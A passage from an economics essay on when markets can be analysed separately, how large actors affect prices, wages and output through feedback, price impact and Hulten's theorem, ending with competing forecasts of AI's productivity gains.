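| 0 | 0 | 3.1 cents | $2.00 | $0 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 3.2 cents | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.9 cents | $2.50 | $2.50 |
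| 0.2 | 0.8 | 14.5 cents | $10.00 | $20.00 |

Even when ε is 0.01 and the wheat analyst's error is negligible, the extra amount maize buyers pay is a tenth of the extra amount wheat buyers pay. The price of maize is never more than about 1.5 cents above normal, but it stays above normal for a long time. As with barley and farm rents, the effect on the other crop can matter even when the feedback is very small.

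Checking each link separately is also not enough, because a hundred links that are each harmless can together ruin the forecast by period 5. Suppose wheat is linked to 100 markets like maize, each with an ε of 0.01, that are not linked to one another. The price of wheat then follows exactly the same path as it does with one such market and an ε of 0.1, because 100 × 0.01² = 0.1².

### How weak is weak enough

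Whether a link is "sufficiently weak" in Fisher and Ando's sense depends on the accuracy required. They explain that if the standard allows any error at all, some link strength above zero will meet it. To know whether the link between wheat and maize in a real economy is weak enough, someone has to measure it.

*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) derives relations between the strongest coupling between parts of a randomly changing system and the error from analysing each part separately. The error also depends on how strongly the components within each part are linked, so an analyst cannot judge the approximation from the links between markets alone.

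Cerina defines the short run as ending when the gap between the true path and the path with the slower variables held fixed first reaches the largest error the analyst will tolerate. In the wheat example with ε at 0.01, the short run never ends for an analyst who tolerates an error of a tenth of a cent, but it ends in period 9 for one who tolerates an error of 10 percent of the true deviation. Cerina acknowledges that the choice of threshold is a weakness, since the answer depends on the unit of measurement.

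After the short run, the analyst can sometimes simplify differently, by assuming that the fast variable has fully adjusted to the current value of the slow one. Cerina finds this idea in Marshall, who compared it to the moon going round an earth that is itself going round the sun. If maize stayed where it was, wheat would settle at x = 2εy, or 2 percent of the maize deviation when ε is 0.01. The correct long-run figure is 2.5 percent, because maize is also moving and is not much slower than wheat. If maize lost only 1 percent of its deviation in each period, the correct figure would be 2.04 percent, close to the 2 percent given by the approximation.

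Schlicht (1985), in *Isolation and Aggregation in Economics*, generalises this into two requirements for any analysis that holds other things equal. The things held fixed must change slowly compared with the process under study, and that process must have little effect on them. Schlicht adds that these requirements apply whether or not the things held fixed are economic. Laws and customs may also change in response to a market, so an economist cannot leave them out merely because they belong to another discipline.

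What counts as an outside cause can therefore depend on how long the analyst watches. Weinberger's *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* gives the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If someone pours in a bucket of water, the greater depth makes the tub drain faster for a while. Once the depth has settled, water leaves as fast as it arrives, so only the tap determines the outflow. Similarly, the price of wheat in period 2 mostly reflects the original shock to wheat, while in period 20 it mostly reflects the price of maize.

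Fisher and Ando's theorems apply strictly to linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles all its effects. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) gives similar long-run results for one class of nonlinear systems, which describe prices in an economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output. These results don't cover industries in which larger producers have lower costs, where one would expect to find large actors.

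### When the actor is one of the parts

The theorems take ε as given. In the wheat example, this is reasonable even for a large buyer, which sends a bigger shock through the same link, like a furnace in Simon's building. If a purchase raises the price of wheat by $10 instead of $1, every later deviation is ten times as large. The percentage errors stay the same, but an error that was too small in cents to matter may now be too large to ignore.

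The strength of the link does depend on size when the actor is itself one of the two parts. Consider a company that sells to households in the region where it pays wages. Let x now be the percentage by which its sales exceed their normal level, and y the percentage by which the region's income does. Both return to normal at the same rates as before. Suppose that an extra 1 percent of income raises the company's sales by 0.4 percent in the next period, and that its wage bill rises in proportion to its sales. If its wages make up a share s of the region's income, a lasting 1 percent rise in sales should eventually raise that income by s percent, before any feedback. This gives

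x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.4y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.1s·x(t) + 0.9y(t)

The round trip is now 2 × 0.1s × 10 × 0.4 = 0.8s. For a shop that pays 1 percent of the region's income (s = 0.01), it is 0.008. An analyst who ignores the shop's effect on income therefore underestimates the total effect of a sales shock on the shop's sales by 0.8 percent. This case is a good candidate for the second theorem because the shop barely affects the region, even though the region strongly affects the shop.

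If the company grows until it pays a third of the region's income, the round trip becomes 0.27, and the same analysis underestimates the effect on sales by 27 percent. Households and the company's wage bill still respond as they did before. The company is 33 times larger relative to the region, but a 1 percent shock to its sales has about 45 times the total effect on regional income, because the feedback adds to the direct effect.

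The theorem is still true for the large company, but its condition may no longer hold. A company's growth can therefore make an analysis wrong that was accurate when first checked, even if the rest of the economy works as before. In the wheat example, each time ε doubles, feedback comes to make up most of the deviation a little over two periods sooner. Increasing ε tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, moves that point from period 13 to period 6. The one-market forecast thus becomes useful for fewer periods, fairly gradually at first, and an analyst who looks only at the first few periods may see no warning.

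Fast growth is also a problem because the equations treat s as constant while the effects of a shock play out. A deviation in regional income takes more than six periods to shrink by half. If the company doubles in size every three periods, s changes faster than the effects it is supposed to determine, and Schlicht's requirement that the fixed factors change slowly also fails.

### Capacity limits and other people's reactions

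The explosion above an ε of 0.22 is a property of the equations, not a forecast. It cannot happen in the company example, because s cannot exceed 1 and the round trip is at most 0.8. Quantities eventually stop growing because buyers run out of money and farmers and warehouses run out of space, but these limits can make the links stronger before then. Extra demand may mostly increase maize output while growers have spare land and mostly increase the price once they have none, so a single constant ε cannot represent both situations.

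The model also assumes that a high price for one grain always raises the price of the other. Many economic links work in opposite directions. For example, a buyer's orders raise a price, and the higher price makes the buyer order less. If one of the two links in the wheat example were negative, the feedback would reduce the original deviation, and the system would remain stable until ε exceeded √0.55, or about 0.74. Strong links of this kind tend to make prices overshoot before they make deviations grow without limit.

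Other people adjust too. Farmers plant more maize after a few seasons of high prices, which would weaken the effect, but the model leaves this out. Rivals are harder to represent. Fisher (1969), in *Causation and Specification in Economic Theory and Econometrics*, pointed out that even a monopolist can take demand for its product as given, much as a price taker takes prices as given. When a few large firms compete, each firm's best decision depends on what it expects the others to do, and the others are making the same calculation. Fisher thought this was the only case in which the simple picture of a decision-maker responding to outside information breaks down. An ε estimated while a company was too small for its rivals to consider may therefore be wrong once they start to plan around it.

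## What makes an actor large

An actor is large if its choices noticeably change prices, other markets or policy. Measuring its size means estimating how different these would be if it acted differently. Rivals start to plan around a company once its decisions change the prices they face, which can happen at almost any headcount or level of wealth. Someone with $10 billion in index funds who never trades moves no prices from one day to the next. A workshop with 30 employees that makes most of the world's supply of a special lens can raise the price of every instrument that needs the lens by closing for a month. A large actor can also be a group, such as a cartel or many AI agents that react alike.

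The same organisation can be large in one place and small in another. Azar and Vives (2021), in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*, point out that General Motors and Walmart have never employed more than 1 percent of the American workforce, but are often prominent in local labour markets.

### Why traders in big markets take prices as given

Aumann's *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964) made the idea of a negligible trader exact. Aumann argued that an individual's influence is never exactly zero while the number of traders is finite, so a model of a perfectly competitive market should have infinitely many traders, like the points on a line (quoted in the HET Website's *The Continuum Economy*). The core of a market is the set of allocations that no group of traders could improve on for its members by trading only among themselves. Aumann proved that in his model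 the core consists of exactly the allocations that price-taking produces, so even a coalition cannot get a better deal than the market price offers.

Real markets are finite, and a trader in one can usually gain by pretending to want less than it does. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) showed in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* that this gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that the economy either grows by adding exact copies of itself or approaches a limit at which small changes in the economy cause only small changes in equilibrium prices.

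The gain from misreporting can shrink quickly as a market grows. Rustichini's *Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market* models m buyers and m sellers who each know privately what the good is worth to them. Each trader's misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/m². With 100 traders on each side instead of 10, traders misreport by about a tenth as much, and the effect is about a hundredth as large.

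Whether a producer is large depends on how the efficient size of one firm compares with the size of the market. In Cournot's model, firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. The University of Toronto's online tutorial *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* shows that if anyone can start a firm, total output falls short of the competitive level by at most the output of one firm of efficient size. If buyers want 1,000 units at the competitive price, total output is at least 990 when a firm of efficient size makes 10 units, but could be as low as 600 when it makes 400.

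A large number of traders does not guarantee any of this. Suppose that a pair of gloves is worth $10 and a single glove is worth nothing. With 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right gloves for sale, the owners of right gloves undercut one another until the price reaches zero, because one glove will be left without a match. If someone who owns two right gloves throws one away, the numbers are equal and a right glove can sell for anything up to $10. The same is true with a million left gloves and a million and one right gloves, so an owner with a tiny share of the market can have a very large effect on the price. Postlewaite and Roberts's conditions exclude this case. A thousand exact copies of the original market would have a surplus of a thousand right gloves, which no single owner could remove. A market that instead grows while keeping a surplus of one glove approaches a point where the price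 jumps, which the conditions do not allow.

A market can also be thin even when it contains many people. A city may have a million flats and a million people looking for one, but perhaps only three of those people want a ground-floor workshop on a particular street. Ostroy and Zame (1994), in *Nonatomic economies and the boundaries of perfect competition*, built a model with a continuum of traders and a continuum of slightly different goods, and found that individuals could still affect prices. Individuals typically lose this power when markets are thick.

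Conversely, a trader can be big and have little power. The HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* discusses markets in which a few big traders face a great many small ones. It includes Benyamin Shitovitz's result that big traders who are similar enough can lose their power by competing with each other. For example, two identical companies that each own half of the world's tin may end up selling it at the competitive price, as long as they do not collude.

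### What an extra tonne costs a large buyer

A buyer's size can be calculated from two numbers, its share of purchases and the elasticity of supply. Let w be the price of wheat, Q the total quantity sold and q the quantity that one buyer takes, so that its share is s = q/Q. Other buyers' demand stays fixed. The buyer spends wq. If it takes one more tonne, it pays w for that tonne, and it also raises the price of all the tonnes it was already buying:

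marginal cost = w + q × dw/dQ

Let η be the elasticity of supply. One more tonne is a fraction 1/Q of the total and raises the price by a fraction 1/(ηQ), so dw/dQ = w/(ηQ). Substituting this gives

marginal cost = w(1 + s/η)

Suppose farmers sell 1,000 tonnes at $200 a tonne and η is 0.5. An extra tonne increases the total by 0.1 percent and the price by 0.2 percent, or 40 cents. A buyer of a single tonne pays 40 cents more for it, so another tonne effectively costs $200.40. A buyer of 400 tonnes pays 40 cents more on each, or $160 in all, so another tonne effectively costs $360.

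| Share of purchases | Extra cost if η = 0.5 | Extra cost if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 40% | 80% | 20% |

By this measure, a buyer with 10 percent of a market where supply barely responds to price is as large as one with 40 percent of a market where supply responds readily. As with Marshall's fish, supply responds more over longer periods, so a buyer who is large over a month may be much smaller over a decade.

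The formula overstates the cost if other buyers buy less when the price rises, since this leaves more wheat for the large buyer. If their elasticity of demand is ε (as a positive number), the extra cost becomes s/(η + (1 − s)ε). With ε at 0.5, the buyer with a 40 percent share faces an extra cost of 50 percent instead of 80 percent.

The same reasoning applies to wages. A profit-seeking employer pays a wage of w but hires until the last worker adds w(1 + s/η) to its revenue, where s is its share of jobs and η is the elasticity of labour supply. In Azar and Vives's model of an economy with one industry, the gap between wages and what the last worker adds likewise depends on η and on how concentrated employment is. Suppose η is 2 and a company has 1 percent of a country's jobs but 20 percent of the jobs in one town. Hiring one more worker would cost the company 0.5 percent more than the wage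 if workers could move freely around the country, but 10 percent more if they could not leave town.

### Measured price impact

The most detailed measurements of price impact come from financial markets. Large investors rarely place their whole order at once. They split it into many small ones and trade over hours or days, and researchers call the whole series a metaorder. According to the square-root law, as Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, state it, a metaorder moves the price on average by

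I = Yσ√(Q/V)

where σ is the asset's daily volatility (roughly the size of a typical day's price change), Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the total volume traded in a day, and Y is a constant of around one.

Suppose that a $100 share has a volatility of 2 percent, that investors trade $1 billion of it a day, and that Y is 0.84. Someone who buys $10 million worth pushes the price up by about 17 cents, and someone who buys $100 million worth pushes it up by about 53 cents. The larger order is ten times the size but has only about three times the impact. The price rises along the same square-root curve while the investor is buying, so the average share costs the starting price plus two thirds of the final rise. This adds about $11,000 to the total cost of the smaller order and $354,000 to that of the larger one.

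Researchers disagreed for years about whether the exponent is one half for every stock. Settling the question required estimates accurate to about 0.1 for hundreds of stocks, and data showing which trades came from the same account. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, used records of all accounts that traded liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Across 2,299 data points, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for bias, and Y was about 0.84. The law held for individual traders as well as individual stocks. Sato and Kanazawa therefore rejected two prominent models in which the exponent differs from market to market.

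Researchers without account records have to guess which trades belong together, but they find the same curve. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructed metaorders in Apple shares over 178 trading days, and a square root fitted the data much better than a straight line. When the researchers shuffled the labels marking trades as purchases or sales, agreement between order direction and price direction fell from 86 percent to 51 percent, about what chance would produce. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found the law in European stock-index futures across a 10,000-fold range of order sizes. The smallest orders may follow a straight line.

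Bouchaud and colleagues report that trading an order more slowly hardly reduces its impact on the price. An order that makes up 0.1 percent of trading while it lasts moves the price about as much as an order of the same total size that makes up 1 percent and finishes ten times sooner. There is no agreed explanation. Bonart has proposed deriving the law from the fact that price changes are hard to predict. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this would require market participants to recognise which anonymous trades come from the same investor, and think the law more likely reflects how buying and selling volumes have to balance.

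These measurements show that even modest orders move prices, but they don't give the price impact of a buyer who wants a third of the world's wheat. The law usually applies to orders of up to about a tenth of one day's trading. The impact also fades after the order is complete, whereas a company that mills wheat uses it up and needs more the next month.

### Large in an industry, small in the economy

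A company can have great power over the price of its own product and almost none over wages, incomes or other prices. Neary (2002), in *The road less travelled*, proposed modelling whole economies as collections of firms like this, and Neary (2015), in *International Trade in General Oligopolistic Equilibrium*, developed a full model. Its economy has a continuum of industries with a few firms in each. Neary calls these firms "small in the large but large in the small", because each competes strategically with the others in its industry but takes everything outside it as given. This is rational because each industry is an infinitely small part of the economy.

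In the version that Neary solves explicitly, the price in industry z is

p(z) = (a − b·x(z)) / λ

where x(z) is the industry's output, a and b describe consumers' tastes, and λ is the marginal utility of income, or how much consumers value an extra dollar. The rest of the economy affects demand only through λ. This is an extreme form of Simon's suggestion that distant markets matter mainly through a few broad totals.

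Suppose a is 100, b and λ are both 1, and a unit costs $40 to make. Two competing firms each produce 20 units and sell them at $60. If the firms merge, the merged firm produces 30 units and sells them at $70. An economist can work this out without looking at any other industry, since one merger changes neither λ nor wages. The merged firm has substantial market power, but its domain is still separable.

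This holds for one merger at a time. If firms merged in every industry, they would all want fewer workers at the current wage, so wages and λ would change. As with the town that taxes capital, changes that are negligible individually can add up. The model also assumes that goods are linked only through λ, so no two are particularly close substitutes or complements. Neary's firms affect only their own industry partly because of this assumption about tastes. A company that dominates the wheat market can also affect the maize market, because the two goods are directly linked.

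### Adding a second market to the plan

A large company often owns or needs things in several markets. Suppose that a wheat buyer also holds a stock of maize that it intends to sell. Let π₁(q) be the profit that it makes from buying q tonnes of wheat, h the amount of maize it holds, and p₂(q) the price of maize, which depends on how much wheat it buys. Its total profit is

π(q) = π₁(q) + h·p₂(q)

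and its best plan satisfies

π₁′(q) + h × dp₂/dq = 0

An analyst who studied only the wheat market would include only the first term. The second term is the company's maize holdings, h, times the effect of its wheat purchases on the price of maize. That effect equals the company's price impact on wheat times the coupling between the two markets. If the company needs to buy maize instead of selling it, h is negative.

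Suppose that when the company has bought q million tonnes of wheat, another tonne adds 100 − q dollars to its profit from wheat. Considering wheat alone, it should buy 100 million tonnes. Suppose also that it holds 100 million tonnes of maize, and that every extra million tonnes of wheat it buys raises the price of maize by 10 cents per tonne. Each extra million tonnes of wheat then adds $10 million to the value of the maize, or $10 per tonne of wheat, so the company should buy 110 million tonnes. Compared with buying 100 million, it makes $50 million less on wheat but its maize is worth $100 million more, a net gain of $50 million.

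A company a thousand times smaller holds 100,000 tonnes of maize and would buy 100,000 tonnes of wheat. Each tonne of wheat it buys moves the price of maize by as much as before, but the company has only a thousandth as much maize, so the new term is one cent per tonne of wheat instead of $10. Its best plan changes by 0.01 percent, or 10 tonnes, and the improvement is worth five cents.

The gain thus falls by a factor of a billion when the company shrinks by a factor of a thousand. In this example it varies with the cube of size, because the new term, the percentage change in the plan and the number of tonnes it applies to all grow with the company. If a good forecast of the maize market costs $1 million a year, it is clearly worth buying for this purpose if the company is large, but not if it is small. This supports the modelling claim for large actors with interests in more than one market.

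The example also meets the test for steering. If wheat purchases had no effect on maize, the company would buy 100 million tonnes, so it buys the last 10 million only because they raise the price of maize. An instruction to maximise total profit was enough to make it influence the maize market. If it held no maize and never needed any, the new term would be zero, however much its purchases raised the price of maize. Size therefore creates outside effects by itself, but in this model it gives the company a reason to steer only if the company also has a stake in the other market. A company that needs maize as animal feed wants the price to be lower, so it buys only 90 million tonnes of wheat.

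Such a stake can come from a firm's owners. In the multi-industry version of Azar and Vives's model, a firm that hires more workers lowers the relative price of its own product, raises real wages and raises the relative price of other industries' products. It takes the last effect into account only if its shareholders also own firms in those industries. Doing so can lead it to hire more, and in the model common ownership across the whole economy can raise employment if labour supply is elastic enough. Common ownership within one industry always reduces competition in the model. Together, the three largest American asset managers are the largest shareholder in almost 90 percent of S&P 500 companies, but economists dispute how far managers act on such interests.

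An actor may not need an explicit model to exploit its effect on prices. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, compared two ways of finding trades that are profitable because of the trader's own impact on the price. One method assumed the correct model of the market and estimated its parameters from simulated trades. The other, a reinforcement-learning agent, had no model and learned by trial and error from the same amount of data. At intermediate volatility, the agent found profitable manipulative strategies even with quite limited data. Effects on a second market would probably be harder to learn this way, since they are usually smaller and arrive later.

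### When the unit of profit matters

When a company is large enough to change prices throughout an economy, the plan that maximises its profit can depend on the unit in which it measures profit. Economists trace this problem to Gabszewicz and Vial (1972), *Oligopoly "A la cournot" in a general equilibrium analysis*.

Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2003), in *Cournot-Nash Competition in a General Equilibrium Model of International Trade*, illustrate the problem using a large bread producer whose shareholders eat bread and butter. To put numbers on it, suppose plan A restricts the supply of bread. A loaf costs $3, a tub of butter costs $6, and the company makes a profit of $600, which buys 200 loaves or 100 tubs. Under plan B, the company bakes more, so a loaf costs $2. Butter still costs $6, and the $540 profit buys 270 loaves or 90 tubs. Plan A is therefore better if the company measures its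 profit in butter, but plan B is better if it measures its profit in bread.

A price taker never has to choose between a plan that lets it buy more bread and one that lets it buy more butter. Its decisions don't change the price of either, so a plan that earns enough for more butter also earns enough for more bread.

Counting in dollars does not help. Plan A earns more dollars, but only because the price of butter stays at $6. If the central bank kept the price of bread at $3 instead, butter would cost $9 under plan B and the company would make $810, which still buys 270 loaves or 90 tubs. Plan B would then earn more dollars than plan A, although the company and its shareholders would be in the same position as before.

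The unit in which a firm counts profit can substantially change its output and price. In a numerical example by Dierker and colleagues, a country has one industry with market power and one competitive industry. If the firm with market power counts profit in units of the competitive good, it produces about 0.188 units and charges 2.12. If it counts profit in a basket with equal amounts of both goods, it produces about 0.37 units and charges 1.36. If it counts profit only in units of its own product, it behaves as if it had no market power. Dierker and colleagues note that their model makes the problem particularly severe, because the firm ignores how its output changes wages and the cost of capital.

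"Maximise profit" is therefore an incomplete instruction for a company this large. Neary replies that the paradox is "apparent rather than real", because the missing information is what the recipients of the profit want to buy. This seems right, and in the bread example that information is enough to choose between the plans. Shareholders who eat two loaves with every tub of butter can afford 50 such meals under plan A and 54 under plan B. But someone still has to supply the information, which isn't necessary in Neary's own model because no firm there is large enough to affect the economy as a whole.

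Dierker and colleagues recommend that firms maximise their shareholders' real wealth, which ties the measure of profit to what shareholders consume and does not depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. This measure can be used even when shareholders have different tastes. In Azar and Vives's model, each firm maximises a weighted average of its shareholders' utilities, with more weight on those who have more control. Utility depends on what people can buy, which depends only on relative prices, so the choice of unit does not affect the firm's objective. Azar and Vives also argue that Neary's firms pursue an aim that none of their owners would choose, since every household in his model owns a share of every firm but each firm maximises only its own profit.

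A weighted average of shareholders' utilities requires a way to compare one shareholder's gain with another's, which the ordinary theory of choice does not provide. Azar and Vives note that a model in which managers compete for shareholders' votes can justify the average, if the managers are uncertain about what shareholders prefer. The company's best plan then depends on who owns it and how they vote.

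None of this matters for most companies. If two plans change the relative prices of everything the owners buy by at most 0.01 percent, the choice of unit can reverse the plans' ranking only when their profits are within about 0.01 percent of each other. Some companies are much larger relative to their national economies, and Azar and Vives give Samsung and Hyundai in South Korea as extreme examples. A human or AI manager told to maximise such a company's profit has to decide whose purchases count, including whether the owners' interest in cheap bread matters as much as their interest in dividends.

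## How far the effects of a large actor spread

A company can change prices across an economy and still make little difference to how much the economy produces in total. In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten showed how to calculate that difference for small changes in an economy where every market is competitive. Suppose that a producer's productivity changes, so that it gets more or less output from the same inputs. Then

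percentage change in total output = λ × percentage change in productivity

where λ is the producer's sales divided by GDP. Baqaee (2025) illustrates the theorem with oil in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. Oil sales are normally about 2 percent of GDP, so if oil producers become 1 percent less efficient, total output falls by 0.02 percent.

The weight λ uses all of a producer's sales, including sales to other producers, so the weights in an economy can add up to more than one. Suppose a country produces only bread. A mill uses $50 of labour to make flour and sells it for $50 to a bakery, which adds another $50 of labour and sells the bread for $100. GDP is $100, so the mill's weight is 0.5 and the bakery's is 1. If the bakery gets 1 percent more bread from the same flour and labour, the country has 1 percent more bread. If the mill becomes 1 percent more productive,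 it saves 50 cents of labour, or half a percent of the country's labour, and putting those workers back to work produces half a percent more bread.

Applying the theorem requires no information about supply chains or how easily buyers can find a substitute, for the same reason that underlies Harberger's welfare formula. When there are no gaps between price and cost, moving a barrel of oil from one user to another gains nothing at the margin, so only the value of the oil gained or lost matters.

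*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization* (2025) considers a larger case, in which a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10 percent less productive and total output falls by 2 percent. The paper attributes this result to producers making up for the lost productivity by buying more inputs at current prices. But a change this large could well alter those prices, and then the theorem is only an approximation. It is a first-order result, meaning that it uses the slope of total output at the starting point, which is reliable only for small changes.

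### Inputs that are hard to replace

Walmart and American electricity producers each have sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) show that a large loss of productivity would nevertheless do far more damage in electricity production than at Walmart. Hulten's theorem predicts that equal productivity losses would do equal damage, because the two have equal sales.

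How far the effects spread depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two things when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose a supplier has sales of 4 percent of GDP and no extra workers can move to it. Its product is hard to replace in one case, with an elasticity of 0.2, and easy to replace in the other, with an elasticity of 4. The table shows the change in total output, with Hulten's theorem applied to logarithms.

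| Supplier's productivity | Hulten's theorem | Hard to replace | Easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% | −0.04% | −0.04% | −0.04% |
| Halves | −2.7% | −11.1% | −2.2% |
| Doubles | +2.8% | +1.0% | +3.7% |

For a 1 percent loss, the theorem is right in both cases. When productivity halves, buyers who cannot do without the product bid up its price until the supplier's sales rise from 4 to 40 percent of GDP. Each further loss then does ten times as much damage as it would have at first. Buyers who can go elsewhere do so, and their supplier's share falls to 2.4 percent. Doubling the supply of something hard to replace, by contrast, does little good, because buyers soon have all they can use.

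An economist can therefore estimate the damage from a large shock by looking at how the sales share changed. Baqaee and Farhi average the share before and after:

change in log output ≈ ½ × (λ before + λ after) × change in log productivity

In the oil shocks of the 1970s, OPEC's restrictions and then the Iranian revolution raised the price of a barrel from $3.50 in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979, while production fell by about 13 percent relative to its trend. Multiplying that fall by oil's 1972 share of GDP gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7 percent, gives a loss of 0.61 percent, almost three times as much.

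The size of the shock is the least reliable number in this calculation, because Baqaee and Farhi inferred it from how far production fell behind its trend. The near-tripling does not depend on the size of the shock, because it comes only from the two sales shares. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people work or invest less in response, which would make the loss larger.

Baqaee and Farhi then simulated an economy with the input-output links of 88 American industries and productivity shocks as volatile as the real ones. Positive and negative shocks were equally likely, but negative shocks lowered output more than positive ones raised it. Compared with an economy where Hulten's theorem holds exactly, this asymmetry lowered average output by about 0.2 percent with yearly shocks and 1.3 percent with the larger shocks that build up over four years. These figures assume that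 workers cannot change industry. If they can, the losses are less than half as large.

The results for industries do not carry over to single companies. Industries tend to need one another's products, but companies within an industry mostly sell substitutes, so a failing company's customers can usually turn to a rival. Hulten's theorem therefore overstates the harm from a large failure at a typical company and understates the benefit from a large improvement. A workshop that makes most of the world's supply of a special lens is an exception, because it is as hard to replace as an industry even though its sales are only the size of a company's.

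The theorem also assumes that all producers are price takers, which few large actors are. Baqaee reports a test of this assumption using Belgian tax records. When manufacturers lost 1 percent of their suppliers, their unit costs rose by about 0.3 percent, and when they gained 1 percent, costs fell by about as much. Under perfect competition, costs should not change, because the last supplier to enter or leave would be worth no more to its customers than they paid. Gains from new suppliers could account for around half of Belgian productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) presents a model in which the theorem also generally fails when firms have incomplete information about shocks and borrowing is costly in at least one industry.

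### The hundred largest companies

One company's good or bad year can show up in national output if the company is large enough. Economists long assumed it could not, because the luck of many companies averages out. Suppose a million equal companies have total sales equal to GDP, and the productivity of each varies independently by 12 percent from year to year. Together they move GDP by 12 percent divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012 percent. But a single company with sales of 4 percent of GDP, whose productivity also varies by 12 percent, moves GDP by 0.48 percent, forty times as much as the million small companies together.

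Real economies have many small companies and a few enormous ones. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), Xavier Gabaix used Hulten's theorem to argue that shocks to the enormous companies do not cancel out. He estimated that events specific to the 100 largest American companies explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

The estimate depends on separating a company's own luck from shocks that hit many companies at once, such as a change in interest rates. Gabaix did this by subtracting the average productivity growth of large companies, so a shock that hits some of them harder than others could still be counted as a company's own luck. Even so, a third is much more than the averaging argument implies. The estimate covers only how much large companies contribute to the ups and downs in output. A company can matter a great deal to the level of output without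 having volatile years.

### Hulten's theorem and the AI forecasts

The most cited low forecast of what AI will do for the economy rests on Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated it as a working paper in 2024. Acemoglu reasons that if AI's effects consist of cost savings on particular tasks, then the gain in total productivity is the share of tasks affected times the average saving. Written out, as *AI Economics* (2026) does, the formula is

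gain ≈ tasks AI can do × fraction worth handing over × labour's share of income × saving per task

Suppose that AI can do 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that firms find it worthwhile for 23 percent of those. Labour receives 57 percent of income, and AI saves 27 percent of the labour on each of these tasks. Multiplying these inputs, which are close to Acemoglu's, gives a gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. AI Frontiers attributes the same ten-year gain to Acemoglu in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*.

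Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, made a far higher estimate in November 2025. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and found a time saving of about 80 percent. It then calculated that existing models could add 1.8 percent a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Anthropic later roughly halved this estimate to account for tasks the model failed, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

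The saving per task explains only part of the gap between Acemoglu and Anthropic, though *AI Economics* traces all of it to that saving. Replacing Acemoglu's 27 percent saving with Anthropic's 80 percent in the formula triples his gain to 2.1 percent, but Anthropic's 1.8 percent a year compounds to nearly 20 percent over a decade. Much of the rest probably comes from adoption, since Acemoglu counts only the tasks that firms will find worth handing to AI, and Anthropic did not model how quickly firms take it up. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of both labour and capital.

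An 80 percent saving also raises a problem with the theorem. A worker who needs a fifth of the time can do five times as much, so the same change is both an 80 percent fall in labour and a 400 percent rise in productivity. The choice between these measures makes no difference for a 1 percent change, but for a change this large the correct answer depends on how easily people can replace other work with the work that AI has made cheap. The next table keeps the other inputs unchanged and assumes workers can move freely between tasks.

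| Labour saved per task | Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | Constant spending shares (elasticity 1) | Easy to replace (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% |

With Acemoglu's saving, the elasticity hardly matters and Hulten's theorem is a good guide. With Anthropic's, changing the elasticity can make the answer five times as large. AI is therefore too big a change for the theorem if the savings are this large, but the true gain is not necessarily larger than the theorem implies. If tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, even an infinite improvement in these tasks would raise output by only 2.7 percent, because people would still have to do everything else.

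Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used American data to study how much weak links have limited earlier automation. They found that on a given task, machine productivity had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, yet overall growth did not explode. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports their projections that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

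The gains from automation grow sharply once AI does most of the tasks. Leaving capital aside, if all tasks are needed in fixed proportions and machines do half of them for free, the freed workers can double total output. If machines do 90 percent, output rises tenfold, and if they do 99 percent, a hundredfold. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore expects growth to accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. He adds that weak links may speed up the risks even as they delay the benefits, since damage to one link can do great harm. For example, someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system long before AI had made the whole economy more productive.

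Acemoglu seems to agree about what a large gain would take. He told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). So the main dispute is about how many tasks AI will take over, and how soon. AI Frontiers divides this into three questions: whether AI's uneven abilities are a temporary limit, whether institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation. Acemoglu's inputs came from experiments with early tools and a fixed list of tasks, so his result is weak evidence about systems that can do much more of the work.

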